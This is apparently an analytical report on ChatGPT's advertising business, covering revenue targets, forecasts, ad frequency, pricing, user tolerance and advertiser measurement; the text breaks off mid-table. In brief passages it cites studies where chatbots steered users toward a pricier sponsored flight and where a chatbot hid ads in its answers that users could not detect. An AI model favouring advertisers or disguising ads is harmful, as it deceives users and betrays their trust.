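OpenAI attended the Cannes Lions advertising festival for the first time in June 2026 and made its case to the ad industry there. On June 22 Dave Dugan, OpenAI's head of ad sales, told reporters that people open ChatGPT to research a topic or solve a problem. "They're not coming to ChatGPT to scroll," he said, according to AdExchanger's *At its first ever Cannes*. Dugan had spent more than 12 years at Meta, whose apps depend on people scrolling. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, said the company wanted its ads judged by whether they help people get things done. On June 23 she spoke in a festival session about AI as the place where people search, learn and act, according to Cannes Lions' *Advertising in the Age of AI* (2026).

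Axios says chatbot ads could be unusually lucrative because users may tell the chatbot what they are planning. Meta has to infer that someone is renovating a kitchen from what they look at and click on, while a ChatGPT user may say so and mention a budget and a deadline. To reach that user, a kitchen company gives OpenAI "context hints", phrases describing conversations where its products might be relevant. OpenAI also argues that a single conversation can take someone from a first idea, through a comparison of the options, to a decision. An advertiser would often have to reach the same person in several places to cover those stages.

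This gives ChatGPT a clearer advantage over Meta than over Google. Somebody who types "kitchen fitters near me" into Google has also stated a goal, and Google has sold ads against such searches for 25 years. ChatGPT adds detail, which is valuable only if it makes people more likely to buy. Criteo found that visitors who came to a site from an AI chatbot converted at 1.5 times the rate of those from other referral channels, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT targets Google's $224bn search ad business with $102bn bet* (2026). Criteo was OpenAI's first ad technology partner, so it has an interest in the result. Even if the figure is accurate, it would justify paying only about 50% more per click, while OpenAI's targets require revenue per user to rise 17-fold.

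When people tell ChatGPT their goals, there is less need to guess at their interests. But OpenAI still uses their past chats to choose ads, and advertisers still need tracking tools to learn whether those ads lead to purchases.

Dugan said that about 20% of the questions people ask ChatGPT have direct commercial intent, and that a wider group of questions could lead to a purchase later. His example was someone planning a family trip to the Alps who asks which time of year is best. That person isn't booking yet, but a hotel or ski shop might want their attention. This argument is OpenAI's answer to Elliott's objection that chatbot users are mostly not shopping. The 20% is OpenAI's own figure and depends on which questions the company counts as commercial.

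### A large audience that mostly doesn't pay

OpenAI also has a very large audience, and the Barclays note shows how it could produce $100 billion a year in ad revenue. By 2030, the users who can see ads would send ChatGPT about 2.5 trillion queries a year, a little under half of the 5.25 trillion searches that Barclays uses for Google. Each query would bring in 4.1 cents, 96% of what Google earned per search in 2025. The total would be $102 billion, compared with the roughly $224 billion Google earned from search in 2025.

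According to PPC Land, the most contested part of the projection is its apparent assumption that Google's revenue per query will stay flat. Steven Plimmer, a digital marketer the site quotes, thought ChatGPT could reach 96% of Google's rate only if Google did nothing to raise its own revenue. The objection doesn't affect the target, because the target is a sum of money. If Google were earning 6 cents per search by 2030, ChatGPT would still need only 4.1 cents.

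If only the 20% of ChatGPT queries with direct commercial intent earned this revenue, each would have to bring in about 20 cents, nearly five times Google's average of 4.3 cents. The real gap is smaller, because Google's average includes searches that earn nothing, so its commercial searches bring in more than 4.3 cents each. Even so, the calculation shows why OpenAI wants to sell ads in conversations like the one about the Alps.

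Meta earned $57.03 per user worldwide in 2025, according to Mobile Dev Memo. To meet its targets, OpenAI would need $60 from each user who can see ads. Meta's results show that an online service can earn about that much from a very large international audience. Mobile Dev Memo calls the challenge "surmountable" if OpenAI can quickly and simultaneously build a system that directs ads to the people most likely to buy and an ad format about as effective as Meta's. It gives OpenAI the benefit of the doubt partly because so many OpenAI employees came from Meta.

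Mobile Dev Memo also said its author would become sceptical if OpenAI had not added targeting based on purchases and much better measurement within six to twelve months of April 2026. OpenAI met much of the condition about tools before that deadline. By the Cannes festival, advertisers were spending most of their money on ads priced by the click, and by the end of August most campaigns used either click pricing or bidding that optimizes for an outcome such as a sale. These tools may not work as well as Meta's, which have had many more years of purchase data to learn from.

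OpenAI's other argument is that ads pay for free access. When it announced them in January, OpenAI said they would let more people use its tools with fewer limits or without paying, and Dugan told reporters in Cannes that ads were "a way to subsidize those experiences". This explains why OpenAI wants ad revenue, but not how much advertisers will pay. Ads could also help the business grow, because the revenue would pay for higher limits, which would increase use and create more places for ads.

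That cycle works only if ads don't drive people away. In March OpenAI reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust and said that users rarely dismissed ads, and in August it said its measures of trust and relevance remained strong. It gave no numbers either time. But Digiday's *Why OpenAI’s ad business is still a work in progress* (2026) cites data from Apptopia, an app analytics firm, showing that average daily time per active user fell 18%, from 25.2 minutes on March 2 to 20.6 on May 11. Digiday found no direct link between the drop and the ads, and people may spend less time in ChatGPT because it answers them faster. Still, Barclays assumes that use per person stays constant until 2030, and if people ask fewer questions, each one will have to earn more to bring in the same revenue.

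### One forecast under several names

The $100 billion figure probably has less support than it appears to. Journalists have credited nearly identical numbers to OpenAI, Barclays and the research firm Enders Analysis, but these are very probably all the same forecast.

The revenue per query in the Barclays table follows directly from the revenue per user, so the table is not a separate calculation, even though it also sets out the number of users and the queries they send. At four queries a day, a user sends 1,460 a year, and dividing the revenue per user by that number gives the bank's revenue per query for every year.

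| Year | Revenue per user | Divided by 1,460 queries | Revenue per query (Barclays) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $3.50 | $0.0024 | $0.002 |
| 2027 | $12 | $0.0082 | $0.008 |
| 2028 | $20 | $0.0137 | $0.014 |
| 2029 | $35 | $0.0240 | $0.024 |
| 2030 | $60 | $0.0411 | $0.041 |

Barclays seems to have started with revenue per user, because the round numbers are in that column, though the arithmetic would work in either direction. This is consistent with the earlier report by Drecksler, which attributed the same revenue per user to OpenAI. Barclays probably added the conversion of OpenAI's figures into revenue per query and the comparison with Google.

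Barclays' forecast for the share of OpenAI's revenue that comes from ads also suggests that it used OpenAI's own projections. Barclays expects that share to rise from 8% in 2026 to 36% in 2030. The Information reported that OpenAI expected total revenue of $284 billion in 2030, and its projected ad revenue of $102 billion is 36% of that. If Barclays had built its own model, it would have had to arrive independently at OpenAI's figures for both ad revenue and total revenue.

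In late May, Digiday wrote that Enders projected $25 billion in ChatGPT ad revenue within two years, $53 billion in 2029 and $102 billion in 2030. These figures are the same as OpenAI's reported targets, and a separate model would be unlikely to match all three to the nearest billion. Digiday also says that Enders "charted" the growth, so Enders very likely drew a chart of OpenAI's numbers.

The same article cites Emarketer as the source for revenue per user rising from $3.50 to $60, but those figures come from the Barclays table, which Emarketer reproduced. A reader relying on that citation would think Emarketer expected ChatGPT to earn about $100 billion, when its own forecast for all US chatbots is $5.41 billion.

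Barclays and Enders repeated OpenAI's projection, so they may well find it plausible. But repeating it is much weaker support than reaching the same total from their own assumptions would be.

### What outside analysts expect

New Street Research, which analyzes companies for investors, has published the most optimistic outside estimate. In the last of a series of scenarios for OpenAI's ad business, completed in July 2026, revenue passes $100 billion in less than four years. MediaPost's *How Do You Top $100B In Ad Revenue* (2026) reported the projection and called it "remarkably bullish". Counted from July, revenue would pass that mark before mid-2030, at least as fast as in OpenAI's own plan.

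New Street's $100 billion figure is a scenario, which shows what would happen if certain assumptions held. New Street doesn't necessarily think it is the most likely result, since a series of scenarios usually includes less favorable ones. Like OpenAI's own plan, any scenario of this size depends mostly on revenue per user. Even if ChatGPT's audience tripled, each user would have to bring in about 13 times as much as OpenAI's 2026 target requires.

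New Street has been too optimistic about chatbot ads before. It expected AI agents from Snap and Meta to take in billions of dollars from ads by 2025, then cut that estimate heavily, according to MediaPost's *Pure-Play AI Ad Spending Accelerating*. This is only one revision, but it was for the same kind of product. In the same report, New Street expected ads in Google's AI Overviews to grow from $1.7 billion in 2025 to $16.9 billion in 2027. At that point New Street, like Elliott, expected Google to make money from AI ads sooner than the chatbots would.

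Mark Mahaney, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, gave a forecast between OpenAI's and Emarketer's in January 2026, before the first ChatGPT ad ran. He thought it "reasonable" that OpenAI would earn several billion dollars from ads in 2026 and $25 billion or more by 2030. According to Briefly's *OpenAI could generate $25 billion in annual ad revenue by 2030*, he based this on ChatGPT's likely size by then, the success of other platforms that show ads to people who are ready to buy, and the current size of that market. Windows Central's *Watch out, Google* (2026) reported the estimate as "up to $25 billion", although Mahaney gave that figure as a minimum.

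An ad business of $25 billion would be very large, at more than 60% of the roughly $40 billion that YouTube earned from ads in 2025, but it would be only a quarter of OpenAI's target. Mahaney and OpenAI broadly agree about 2026, and OpenAI plans to reach $25 billion in 2028, so they disagree mostly about the final two years of the forecasts. Mahaney's estimate is also far from Emarketer's. Even if ChatGPT took all US spending on chatbot ads, both could be right only if it earned no more than about 22% of its ad revenue in the United States.

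Sean Wright of Guideline, a firm that tracks ad spending, made a similar projection about two weeks after OpenAI announced its ads. Wright expected advertisers to spend at least $3 billion on ChatGPT in the first year and as much as $20 billion within four years, according to MediaPost's *Benchmarking the chatbot ad market*. Wright didn't derive the projection from Guideline's spending records, since ChatGPT had no ads yet.

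Wright and Mahaney published their estimates more than two months before the press reported OpenAI's $100 billion target, so those estimates are better evidence of outside opinion than the Barclays and Enders figures. They support an ad business of roughly $20 billion to $25 billion. New Street's scenario is the only outside estimate that supports $100 billion.

### Replies to Emarketer's forecast

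OpenAI's August 31 post doesn't mention Emarketer, but it suggests two replies to the forecast. The forecast covers only the United States, and it may underestimate kinds of advertising that don't exist yet.

ChatGPT ads have spread abroad since Emarketer made its forecast. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced 31 more countries in August, and by the end of that month the ads were available in more than 40. OpenAI said that advertisers outside the United States brought in a growing share of revenue. (Some of them may be foreign companies advertising to Americans, so the share of revenue from foreign users could be different.)

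The omission matters, but it can't explain most of the difference. WPP Media estimates that the United States accounts for 60% of worldwide AI ad spending, according to Digiday's *WPP forecasts AI search ads to become fastest growing channel in advertising*. If chatbots had the same split in 2030, Emarketer's $5.41 billion would correspond to about $9 billion worldwide. WPP Media expects spending to grow further as AI ads reach more countries. If the US share fell to 30%, the worldwide total would be about $18 billion, which is close to Guideline's upper figure but still far below $100 billion.

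The users' locations weaken the reply further. Mobile Dev Memo assumes that the United States and Canada will have 10% of ChatGPT's 2.75 billion weekly users in 2030. If Emarketer is right about US revenue, those users would bring in about $20 each. To reach $100 billion, OpenAI would need about $38 from each user in the rest of the world. North Americans usually bring in the most revenue per user, so OpenAI is very unlikely to reach its target unless Emarketer is also badly wrong about the United States.

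New ad formats could make Emarketer's forecast wrong. OpenAI said in January that people might soon be able to ask an ad questions before deciding whether to buy, and in August that it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to deal with customers inside ChatGPT. Mahaney thought a conversational format could transform advertising and attract companies that want to reach serious buyers. *Putting ads in AI*, from the venture capital firm a16z, describes an AI agent that would take a user's request for a product, choose from a list of sponsored and unsponsored options, and complete the purchase.

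Purchases inside the chat could be worth far more than ordinary ads. If someone books a $600 hotel stay through ChatGPT and the hotel pays a 5% commission, OpenAI earns $30, as much as it would get from 2,000 ad impressions at the $15 per thousand that Emarketer expects. The hotel might pay this out of the commissions it now gives to booking sites, which would bring new money into the ad market. The market could then grow larger than a forecast based on impressions and prices would suggest.

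Emarketer expects chatbot advertising to grow more than fivefold by 2030, and it has a separate scenario in which chatbots take money from search. PPC Land's *EMARKETER says US AI ad spend hits $68bn by 2030* (2026) attributes the gap between Emarketer's forecast and OpenAI's targets partly to what each side counts and partly to Emarketer's doubts about prices and growth in use. New formats are relevant to both. If Emarketer didn't count commissions as advertising, OpenAI could earn a great deal from them without proving the forecast wrong.

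OpenAI has also promised that advertisers will not influence ChatGPT's answers. It can easily keep that promise when an ad appears below an answer. Keeping it would be much harder if an agent picked a hotel from a list on which some hotels had paid to appear, because the commission would give OpenAI a reason to prefer the hotels that pay.

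## How many ads a chatbot can carry, and at what price

To earn $100 billion from ads in 2030, OpenAI needs about $36 a year from each of the 2.75 billion weekly users it expects by then. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in early December 2026 that ChatGPT ads had been earning revenue at a rate of $2 billion a year before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). OpenAI had reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September, so it was earning about $1.70 a year from each. Revenue per user has to rise about 22-fold while the number of users more than doubles.

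Friar also gave a rate of $3 billion just after Cyber Monday, or $2.50 per user. Revenue per user would have to rise 14- to 15-fold from there. But retailers advertise unusually heavily at that time of year, so the earlier figure is the safer starting point.

Meta earned $57.03 per user in 2025, about 34 times what ChatGPT was earning before the holidays. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap because Meta divides its revenue by the people who use its apps each day, a more active group than weekly users. OpenAI's goal of $36 per user is a little under two thirds of Meta's figure.

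### How many ads the targets require

Emarketer expects a price of $15 per thousand impressions in 2030. At that price, OpenAI would need 3.3 trillion impressions a year to earn the $50 billion that Elliott assumes it wants from the United States. Emarketer's own forecast would require about 360 billion.

Only ChatGPT users would see these ads. Emarketer estimates that they make up nearly three quarters of the 152.9 million Americans who use generative AI, or about 113 million people. The table shows how many ads each of them would have to see per day if ChatGPT earned all the money. The middle column assumes that the US accounts for only 15% of OpenAI's target, the same as the country's estimated share of users.

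| Price per thousand impressions | $5.41 billion (Emarketer's forecast) | $15 billion (15% of OpenAI's target) | $50 billion (half of OpenAI's target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 9 | 24 | 81 |
| $25 | 5 | 15 | 48 |
| $60 | 2 | 6 | 20 |

If the number of American users doubled by 2030, every figure in the table would halve. Reaching the $50 billion target at Emarketer's price would still require 40 ads per user per day, or ten per reply at the four queries a day that Barclays assumes.

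Emarketer's forecast also looks hard to reach on this basis. With 113 million users each making four queries a day, reaching $5.41 billion would take about two ads per reply, whereas Elliott thinks one ad in nearly every commercial reply would be enough. Perhaps Americans use ChatGPT more than the worldwide average, or Emarketer expects them to by 2030. Some of the ads would appear in other chatbots.

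The worldwide calculation is more reliable, because the Barclays table gives both the revenue and the number of queries. OpenAI would need 4.1 cents per query, so one ad under every reply would have to sell for $41 per thousand impressions. At $15 per thousand, each reply would need 2.7 ads, including replies about homework and code. If OpenAI advertised only in the 20% of conversations that it considers directly commercial, each reply there would need about 14 ads at the same $15 price.

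Digiday mistakenly credits both the 4.1 cents per query and the revenue per user to Emarketer. Emarketer couldn't expect 4.1 cents from the average query, because it expects each ad to bring in 1.5 cents and thinks ads belong mainly in commercial replies.

### How often ChatGPT shows ads

Several companies that sell tracking or marketing services have measured how often ChatGPT shows ads, and their results range from under 5% of replies to 77%. Ads became much more common during 2026, which explains part of the range, and the choice of prompts probably explains most of the rest.

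The ad-tracking firm Adthena found the lowest rate, with ads on 4.47% of US queries between March and May. It had collected almost 850,000 AI search queries in the United States and Britain, according to Rijo (2026), in *Retail took 39% of ChatGPT ads on 24% of US queries*. In mid-June, Evertune's *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* reported ads in about 13% of more than 400,000 responses. Similarweb's *How ChatGPT Ads Are Reshaping Paid Search* reported ads in 14% of US desktop responses in May and 26% in June, after OpenAI opened its self-serve tool.

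Other trackers reported far higher rates. Writesonic, a marketing software company, recorded a jump to 47.7% in late May. The marketing agency Seer Interactive reported 77% in July, in *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* (2026). Its sample is the prompts it tracks for clients in 97 workspaces, so it doesn't represent ChatGPT use in general. Business software and security companies, which Seer describes as quick to test a new channel, accounted for more than a third of the ad impressions. After publishing the first version of the article, Seer revised its rate for June 9 from 7.1% to 38%, so its growth curve is not very dependable.

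SE Ranking, which makes software for search marketers, used a broader set of 50,000 prompts in 20 categories. Its *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* puts the rate at about a quarter. Cloro's *ChatGPT Ads Penetration Study* found a rate of 51% in the United States, but says its prompts are mostly commercial and the rate is not the share of all ChatGPT use.

| Tracker | Period | Sample | Share with an ad |
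|---|---|---|---|
| Adthena, from Rijo | March to May | US queries | 4.5% |
| Similarweb | May, then June | US desktop responses | 14%, then 26% |
| Writesonic | Late May | Tracked prompts | 47.7% |
| Evertune | Published in June | More than 400,000 responses | 13% |
| Seer Interactive | June 9, then July | Prompts tracked for clients | 38%, then 77% |
| SE Ranking | Published in August | 50,000 prompts in 20 categories | About 25% |
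| Cloro | 2026 | Mostly commercial US prompts | 51% |

A team of academics found fewer ads than any of these trackers, with under three per hundred conversations. Emma Lurie and three colleagues ran more than 127,000 conversations from 91 simulated accounts and got 3,602 ads, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Timing may explain part of the difference, because they published the study in August and describe it as covering the first phase of ChatGPT ads.

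Some of the figures also measure different things. A conversation usually contains several replies, so the share of conversations with an ad is higher than the share of replies with one. Similarweb's article uses the two terms interchangeably. It also reports that 66.3% of ads appear after the second prompt or later. A tracker that sends only one prompt would miss those ads.

The same problem affects the best-known later figure. In September, *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reported that rate for US desktop users. In June, Evertune had found ads in 6.7% of replies about games and 17.8% of replies about home and garden. Ads in gaming conversations very likely became more common over the summer, but by less than the sevenfold difference between 6.7% and 47%, because the June figure counts single replies and the September figure counts whole chats,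 which can contain several replies.

Sensor Tower, an app analytics firm, provides the clearest evidence of growth because it compares two months using the same measure. It found that the mobile app showed roughly twice as many ads per hour in July as in April, according to Emarketer's *ChatGPT’s ad inventory expands, attracts big brands despite basic ad tools*. People may also have spent less time in the app, as Apptopia found for the spring. If time per user fell by 18%, twice as many ads per hour would mean about 64% more ads per user per day.

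### Room for more ads

OpenAI could still show many more ads per reply. Adthena found an average of 1.06 ads in ChatGPT replies that had any, compared with 3.53 in Google's AI answers. OpenAI is also opening more subjects to advertisers. In August it began allowing some health and finance ads, as Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. It had changed its ad rules four times since March.

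SE Ranking found ads on 28.7% of healthcare prompts in ChatGPT, compared with 2.6% in Google's AI Mode. The rates for news and politics were 28.8% and 6.8%. The ChatGPT rates are surprisingly high, because OpenAI's launch rules barred ads alongside health and politics. SE Ranking's categories may include harmless questions that OpenAI doesn't consider sensitive, such as which running shoes are good for the knees. If they don't, OpenAI's filters are missing many sensitive prompts.

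As ads spread to less commercial subjects, OpenAI has more trouble finding relevant ones. About 14% of the ads in SE Ranking's sample were unrelated to the prompt's topic, and the share was above 50% for relationships and for news and politics, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows*. Seer thinks ads are matching replies better, but its own scores are mixed. The share of ads with no meaningful connection fell from 22% to 4%, but the share clearly on topic also fell, from 50% to 38%.

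An irrelevant ad still counts as an impression, but few people click on it. This limits how much OpenAI can earn by putting ads in more replies, especially now that most advertisers pay per click or per result.

### What advertisers pay

OpenAI's price per thousand impressions fell from $60 at launch to $25 about ten weeks later, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses*. OpenAI then let advertisers bid per click, at early prices of around $3 to $5.

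With click pricing, the revenue from a thousand impressions depends on the click rate, which Similarweb measured at 0.68% in May and 0.50% in June. At the June rate, a thousand impressions produce five clicks, which bring in $15 to $25 at the early click prices. ChatGPT may therefore already have been close to the $15 that Emarketer expects in 2030. This estimate is rough because click prices may have changed by June and OpenAI publishes no average.

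Revenue may have risen even though the price fell. Between May and June, the share of US desktop responses with an ad rose by 86%, while the click rate fell by 26%. If advertisers paid the same per click in both months, each ad earned 26% less, but average revenue per response rose by 37%.

*AdsWorldEngine* (2026) describes a more direct test, a 20-day live experiment in Microsoft's Copilot with a new system for deciding when to show an ad and which one to choose. The system increased the share of replies with ads by 74% and revenue per thousand by 22%. If that means revenue per thousand replies, as it usually would in a search business, each ad brought in about 30% less, but the additional ads more than made up for the drop.

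In both cases, revenue grew less than half as much in percentage terms as the number of ads. OpenAI could keep increasing revenue this way for some time, but it would need more and more ads for each additional dollar.

The number of bidders could push the price in the other direction. Most ChatGPT replies have room for one ad, so advertisers have to outbid each other for it. Adthena argues that ads were cheap at first because few companies were bidding, and that costs will rise as more join, according to Rijo. OpenAI's price could hold up if advertisers arrive faster than it adds ad space, but some of the space will stay empty if they arrive more slowly. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) notes that a search page shows fewer ads than it has room for when there aren't enough eligible bidders.

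### What it would take to reach the target

The next table combines the number of ads with the price per thousand impressions that advertisers would have to pay for OpenAI to reach its worldwide target. It assumes the 2.5 trillion queries in the Barclays table.

| Share of all replies with ads | One ad in each | 3.53 ads in each, as in Google's AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $205 | $58 |
| 50% | $82 | $23 |
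| 100% | $41 | $12 |

If half of all replies carried as many ads as Google's AI answers do, a price of $23 per thousand impressions would be enough to meet the target. That is close to the estimated price in mid-2026, so the target is arithmetically possible without a large price increase.

At $20 per thousand impressions, the $2 billion run rate corresponds to about 100 billion ads a year, or roughly one for every ten queries Barclays projects for 2026. The combination in the table requires about 1.8 ads per query and 2.4 times as many queries. OpenAI would have to sell more than 40 times as many ads while the price stayed about the same, even though many of them would be shown to people in countries where advertisers generally pay less.

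SE Ranking found that Google's AI Mode shows ads about as often as ChatGPT does, on 25% to 30% of commercial queries, according to Kitson's *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (2026). During the holiday season, ads in Google's AI answers were concentrated in apparel and electronics, as the title of Southern's *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (2026) indicates. Putting several ads in half of all ChatGPT replies would go far beyond what Google, the most experienced seller of search ads, does in its own chat product.

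OpenAI would probably have to earn much more from each ad. Similarweb gives a benchmark click rate of about 6.4% for Google search ads, nearly 13 times ChatGPT's rate in June. If ChatGPT's ads reached even a quarter of Google's rate, a thousand impressions would bring in $48 to $80 at the early click prices. Showing one ad in somewhere between half and 85% of all replies would then be enough.

Ad prices may also be lower because poorer users seem more likely to see the ads. Lurie and colleagues found that the odds of receiving an ad fell by 2% for every $1,000 increase in the median household income associated with a simulated account. At that rate, the odds would be about 50% higher for an account with an associated income $20,000 lower. The researchers don't explain the pattern or show that OpenAI intended it. But OpenAI does deliberately exclude some of its most valuable audience, because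 people who pay for the more expensive subscriptions see no ads.

### How many ads users will accept

People say they dislike ads in chatbots, but most also say they will put up with them. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey of only 48 people, in which 64.6% called ads in chatbot replies unacceptable and 4.2% called them acceptable. In Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, 83% said they would keep using free tiers with ads, and only 6% said they would move to a paid tier. Forrester's sample was larger but fairly narrow, consisting of 409 members of its own panel who use AI answer services.

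These answers are only about whether a service has ads at all. Someone who would tolerate one labeled ad at the bottom of a reply might not tolerate four, and OpenAI probably needs to show closer to four to meet its target unless its ads become much more valuable.

Digiday also cites data from Pulsar, which tracks online discussion, in which sentiment toward ChatGPT ads rose from −17.9% at launch to 49.3% by mid-April. This is weak evidence of how users feel, because Pulsar found some of the strongest support among marketers and business people, who may like the ads because they want to buy ad space.

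Evidence from actual use is limited too. Apptopia found that time spent fell in the spring, even among the most active tenth of users, whose time dropped by 14.5%, but the decline has no proven link to the ads. Similarweb reports that 65.3% of sessions continue after an ad appears. Many conversations end because the user has an answer, so nobody can tell whether ads make people leave without the same figure for sessions that had no ad. OpenAI could find out by withholding ads from a random group of users and comparing their use of ChatGPT with that of users who see ads.

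Experiments provide better evidence on the format. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, took 258 conversations and placed the same ad before the reply, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared the versions in pairs, with and without a "Sponsored" label, and answered six questions about each pair, producing 18,576 judgments. They tended to prefer versions with less noticeable ads, and labeling the ads shifted their preference toward ads nearer the end of the reply.

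OpenAI's launch format, a labeled ad below the answer, is therefore close to what users in the experiment liked best. But advertisers want people to notice their ads, and moving ads higher to get more clicks would probably annoy users more. The experiment only measured which versions of a reply users preferred, so it can't show how many users OpenAI would lose.

*Ads that Talk Back* (Tang et al., 2024) tested a more intrusive method on 179 people, using a chatbot that worked personalized product ads into its answers. Participants had trouble detecting the ads and even preferred the replies with hidden ads. Hidden ads might therefore cause few complaints in the short run, but they would break OpenAI's promise to label ads and keep them separate from answers. US consumer protection rules also treat advertising as deceptive if it misleads people into thinking it is independent.

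More ads also make the free product worse, which could reduce its value to both users and OpenAI. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a company that chooses the quality and number of ads for each subscription tier. In one version of the model, heavy advertising makes the cheapest tiers so poor that they are hardly an alternative to the expensive ones. A moderate limit on ads can then make some cheap tiers better for users, even though the company earns less from ads and so spends less on quality. This result depends on assumptions about how much ads annoy people, which nobody has measured well for ChatGPT.

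Users annoyed by ads can also use a different chatbot. Anthropic has promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of ads, while Microsoft places ads below Copilot's answers, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Forrester expects some people who dislike ads to switch to ad-free services if the cost is similar.

### Keeping ads out of the answers

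OpenAI's rule that ads must not influence answers protects users' trust, but it prevents the company from selling ChatGPT's recommendations, which might be its most valuable product. Awan, an OpenAI executive, told reporters in May that ads "do not influence the core organic model", according to Axios.

Chatbots can favor advertisers if their operators ask them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier study by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 leading models, when gently prompted, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The study didn't test ChatGPT's live ads, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI has broken its rule.

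The available data are consistent with OpenAI keeping its promise. Lurie and colleagues found that ads were clearly separated from the answer text. In Seer's sample, ChatGPT mentioned the advertiser in its reply only 5.4% of the time. SE Ranking found that ChatGPT cited the advertiser as a source in 3.6% of ad placements, compared with 11.5% in Google's AI Mode. If OpenAI were heavily favoring advertisers, these shares would probably be higher.

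They can't rule out a small bias. A proper test would compare how often ChatGPT recommends a company before and after it starts advertising, with similar companies that don't advertise as a control. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* points out that users can't inspect ChatGPT's training. They have to rely on OpenAI's word or on outside audits, and OpenAI will have more reason to bend the rule if ordinary ads don't bring in enough money.

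## Whether advertisers will move their budgets to ChatGPT

OpenAI's ad revenue target for 2030 is about a third of what advertisers now spend on search worldwide, so most of the money would have to come from budgets that go to Google, Meta and other established sellers. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had 100,000 advertisers. But much of the early money came from experimental budgets, and the largest study so far found that the ads brought shops far less revenue per dollar spent than Google's search ads.

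### The first campaigns

Early buyers couldn't tell whether the ads worked. Two executives at agencies with clients in the pilot told The Information that they couldn't show any measurable effect on those clients' business. At the time, OpenAI gave advertisers little more than total views and clicks, so the ads may have had an effect that the agencies couldn't measure.

Many buyers couldn't spend the money they had committed. Digiday's *As OpenAI’s ChatGPT ad delivery improves* describes an advertiser that committed $250,000 and spent only $2,500 in four weeks. (Digiday writes that the advertiser got 200 "clients" in return, presumably meaning clicks, since $2,500 buys about 42,000 impressions at $60 per thousand, and 200 clicks would be a typical click rate of 0.5%.) An executive at a major agency said that until mid-April OpenAI could use only about $100 per client per week. Before showing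 an ad, OpenAI checks whether the conversation is sensitive, then whether the ad is relevant, and only then compares bids.

These accounts are hard to reconcile with the $100 million run rate that OpenAI announced in late March. To reach that rate, about 600 advertisers would each have to spend roughly $3,200 a week on average. A few large brands may have spent far more than the rest, or OpenAI may have counted some money that advertisers had committed but not yet spent.

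Some agencies asked OpenAI to release their unspent money, and Digiday reported that OpenAI's staff struggled to see why. Netflix, by contrast, offered advertisers refunds when it had too few viewers for its first ads. Some well-known brands told their agencies that they wouldn't return to ChatGPT without an intermediary they trusted. By May the supply of ads had improved, and four of the seven executives Digiday interviewed were spending more.

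Most advertisers were patient because they didn't want to miss the next big ad channel. Digiday's *ChatGPT ad delivery struggles are testing advertiser patience* quotes reporter Krystal Scanlon as saying that no one would hold back, even if they were a bit frustrated. Robert Tadros, who runs the agency Impressive, compared ChatGPT to early Google and said "the upside is in being first, not being efficient", according to AdNews' *Advertisers say ChatGPT Ads have closed the measurement gap* (2026). OpenAI's salespeople had told pilot brands to use their innovation budgets, which pay for tests that don't need an immediate return, so spending from those budgets is a poor guide to whether the ads work.

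### Measurement tools and what buyers still want

OpenAI has added measurement tools quickly since May, when it introduced a tracking pixel and the Conversions API. *ChatGPT Ads' New Measurement Tools Explained* (O'Neil, 2026) lists the main additions up to early August. Advertisers can set the system to look for people who are likely to buy, not just click. They can also connect ChatGPT ads to AppsFlyer and Adjust, two services that track what people do in mobile apps after seeing an ad. O'Neil's agency, Floodlight, is enthusiastic about the update, but it sells ChatGPT advertising services.

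Targeting by location was probably the most important addition for measurement, because it allows a controlled test. BlueAlpha's *How to Measure Whether ChatGPT Ads Actually Drive Revenue* describes a test in which an advertiser shows ads in some regions, withholds them in similar ones, and compares sales. If sales rise by 5% where the ads run and by 3% elsewhere, the ads probably caused the extra two points, which advertisers call lift. A tracking pixel can't measure lift, because some of the people who clicked would have bought anyway.

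BlueAlpha, which sells such tests, says location targeting began on May 22. MediaPost's *Data Reveals ChatGPT Ads Not Performing* says it began in August, citing "a quick search on ChatGPT". May is almost certainly right, because PPC Land reported ZIP code targeting in June.

In early September, AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate* reported what buyers said would make them spend more. Most wanted better measurement, including figures on how competitors' ads perform. Scott Ensign of the agency Butler/Till wanted a way to manage several advertisers in one place and clearer instructions for writing context hints. Rajeev Nair co-founded Lifesight, a measurement company that advertises on ChatGPT. He called the platform "very rudimentary" and wanted OpenAI to support outside tools for measuring lift.

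Nair also said advertisers might wait because an ad's effect can be delayed. For example, someone who asks for help with a résumé may see an ad for the design service Canva and subscribe weeks later. Lifesight needs about six months of data to estimate such effects, and Nair said advertisers will keep paying from test budgets until then.

OpenAI has also given many advertisers credits, which work like gift cards. It told AdExchanger that its $1 billion run rate excludes these credits, but they may have inflated the number of advertisers.

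### How well the ads sell

The largest study so far is an October 2026 working paper by Maximilian Kaiser of the Vienna University of Economics and Business and Christian Schulze of the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management. It covers 1,898 online shops with about $16 billion in annual sales, according to Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*. The market research company Grips Intelligence provided the shops' Google Analytics data free of charge. The data include nearly 10 billion visits between June 2025 and August 22, 2026.

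Kaiser and Schulze compared visits from ChatGPT ads with visits from Google search ads for 102 shops that advertised in ChatGPT. The last row of the table follows from the other two.

| | ChatGPT ads | Google search ads |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per visit | $0.89 | $2.45 |
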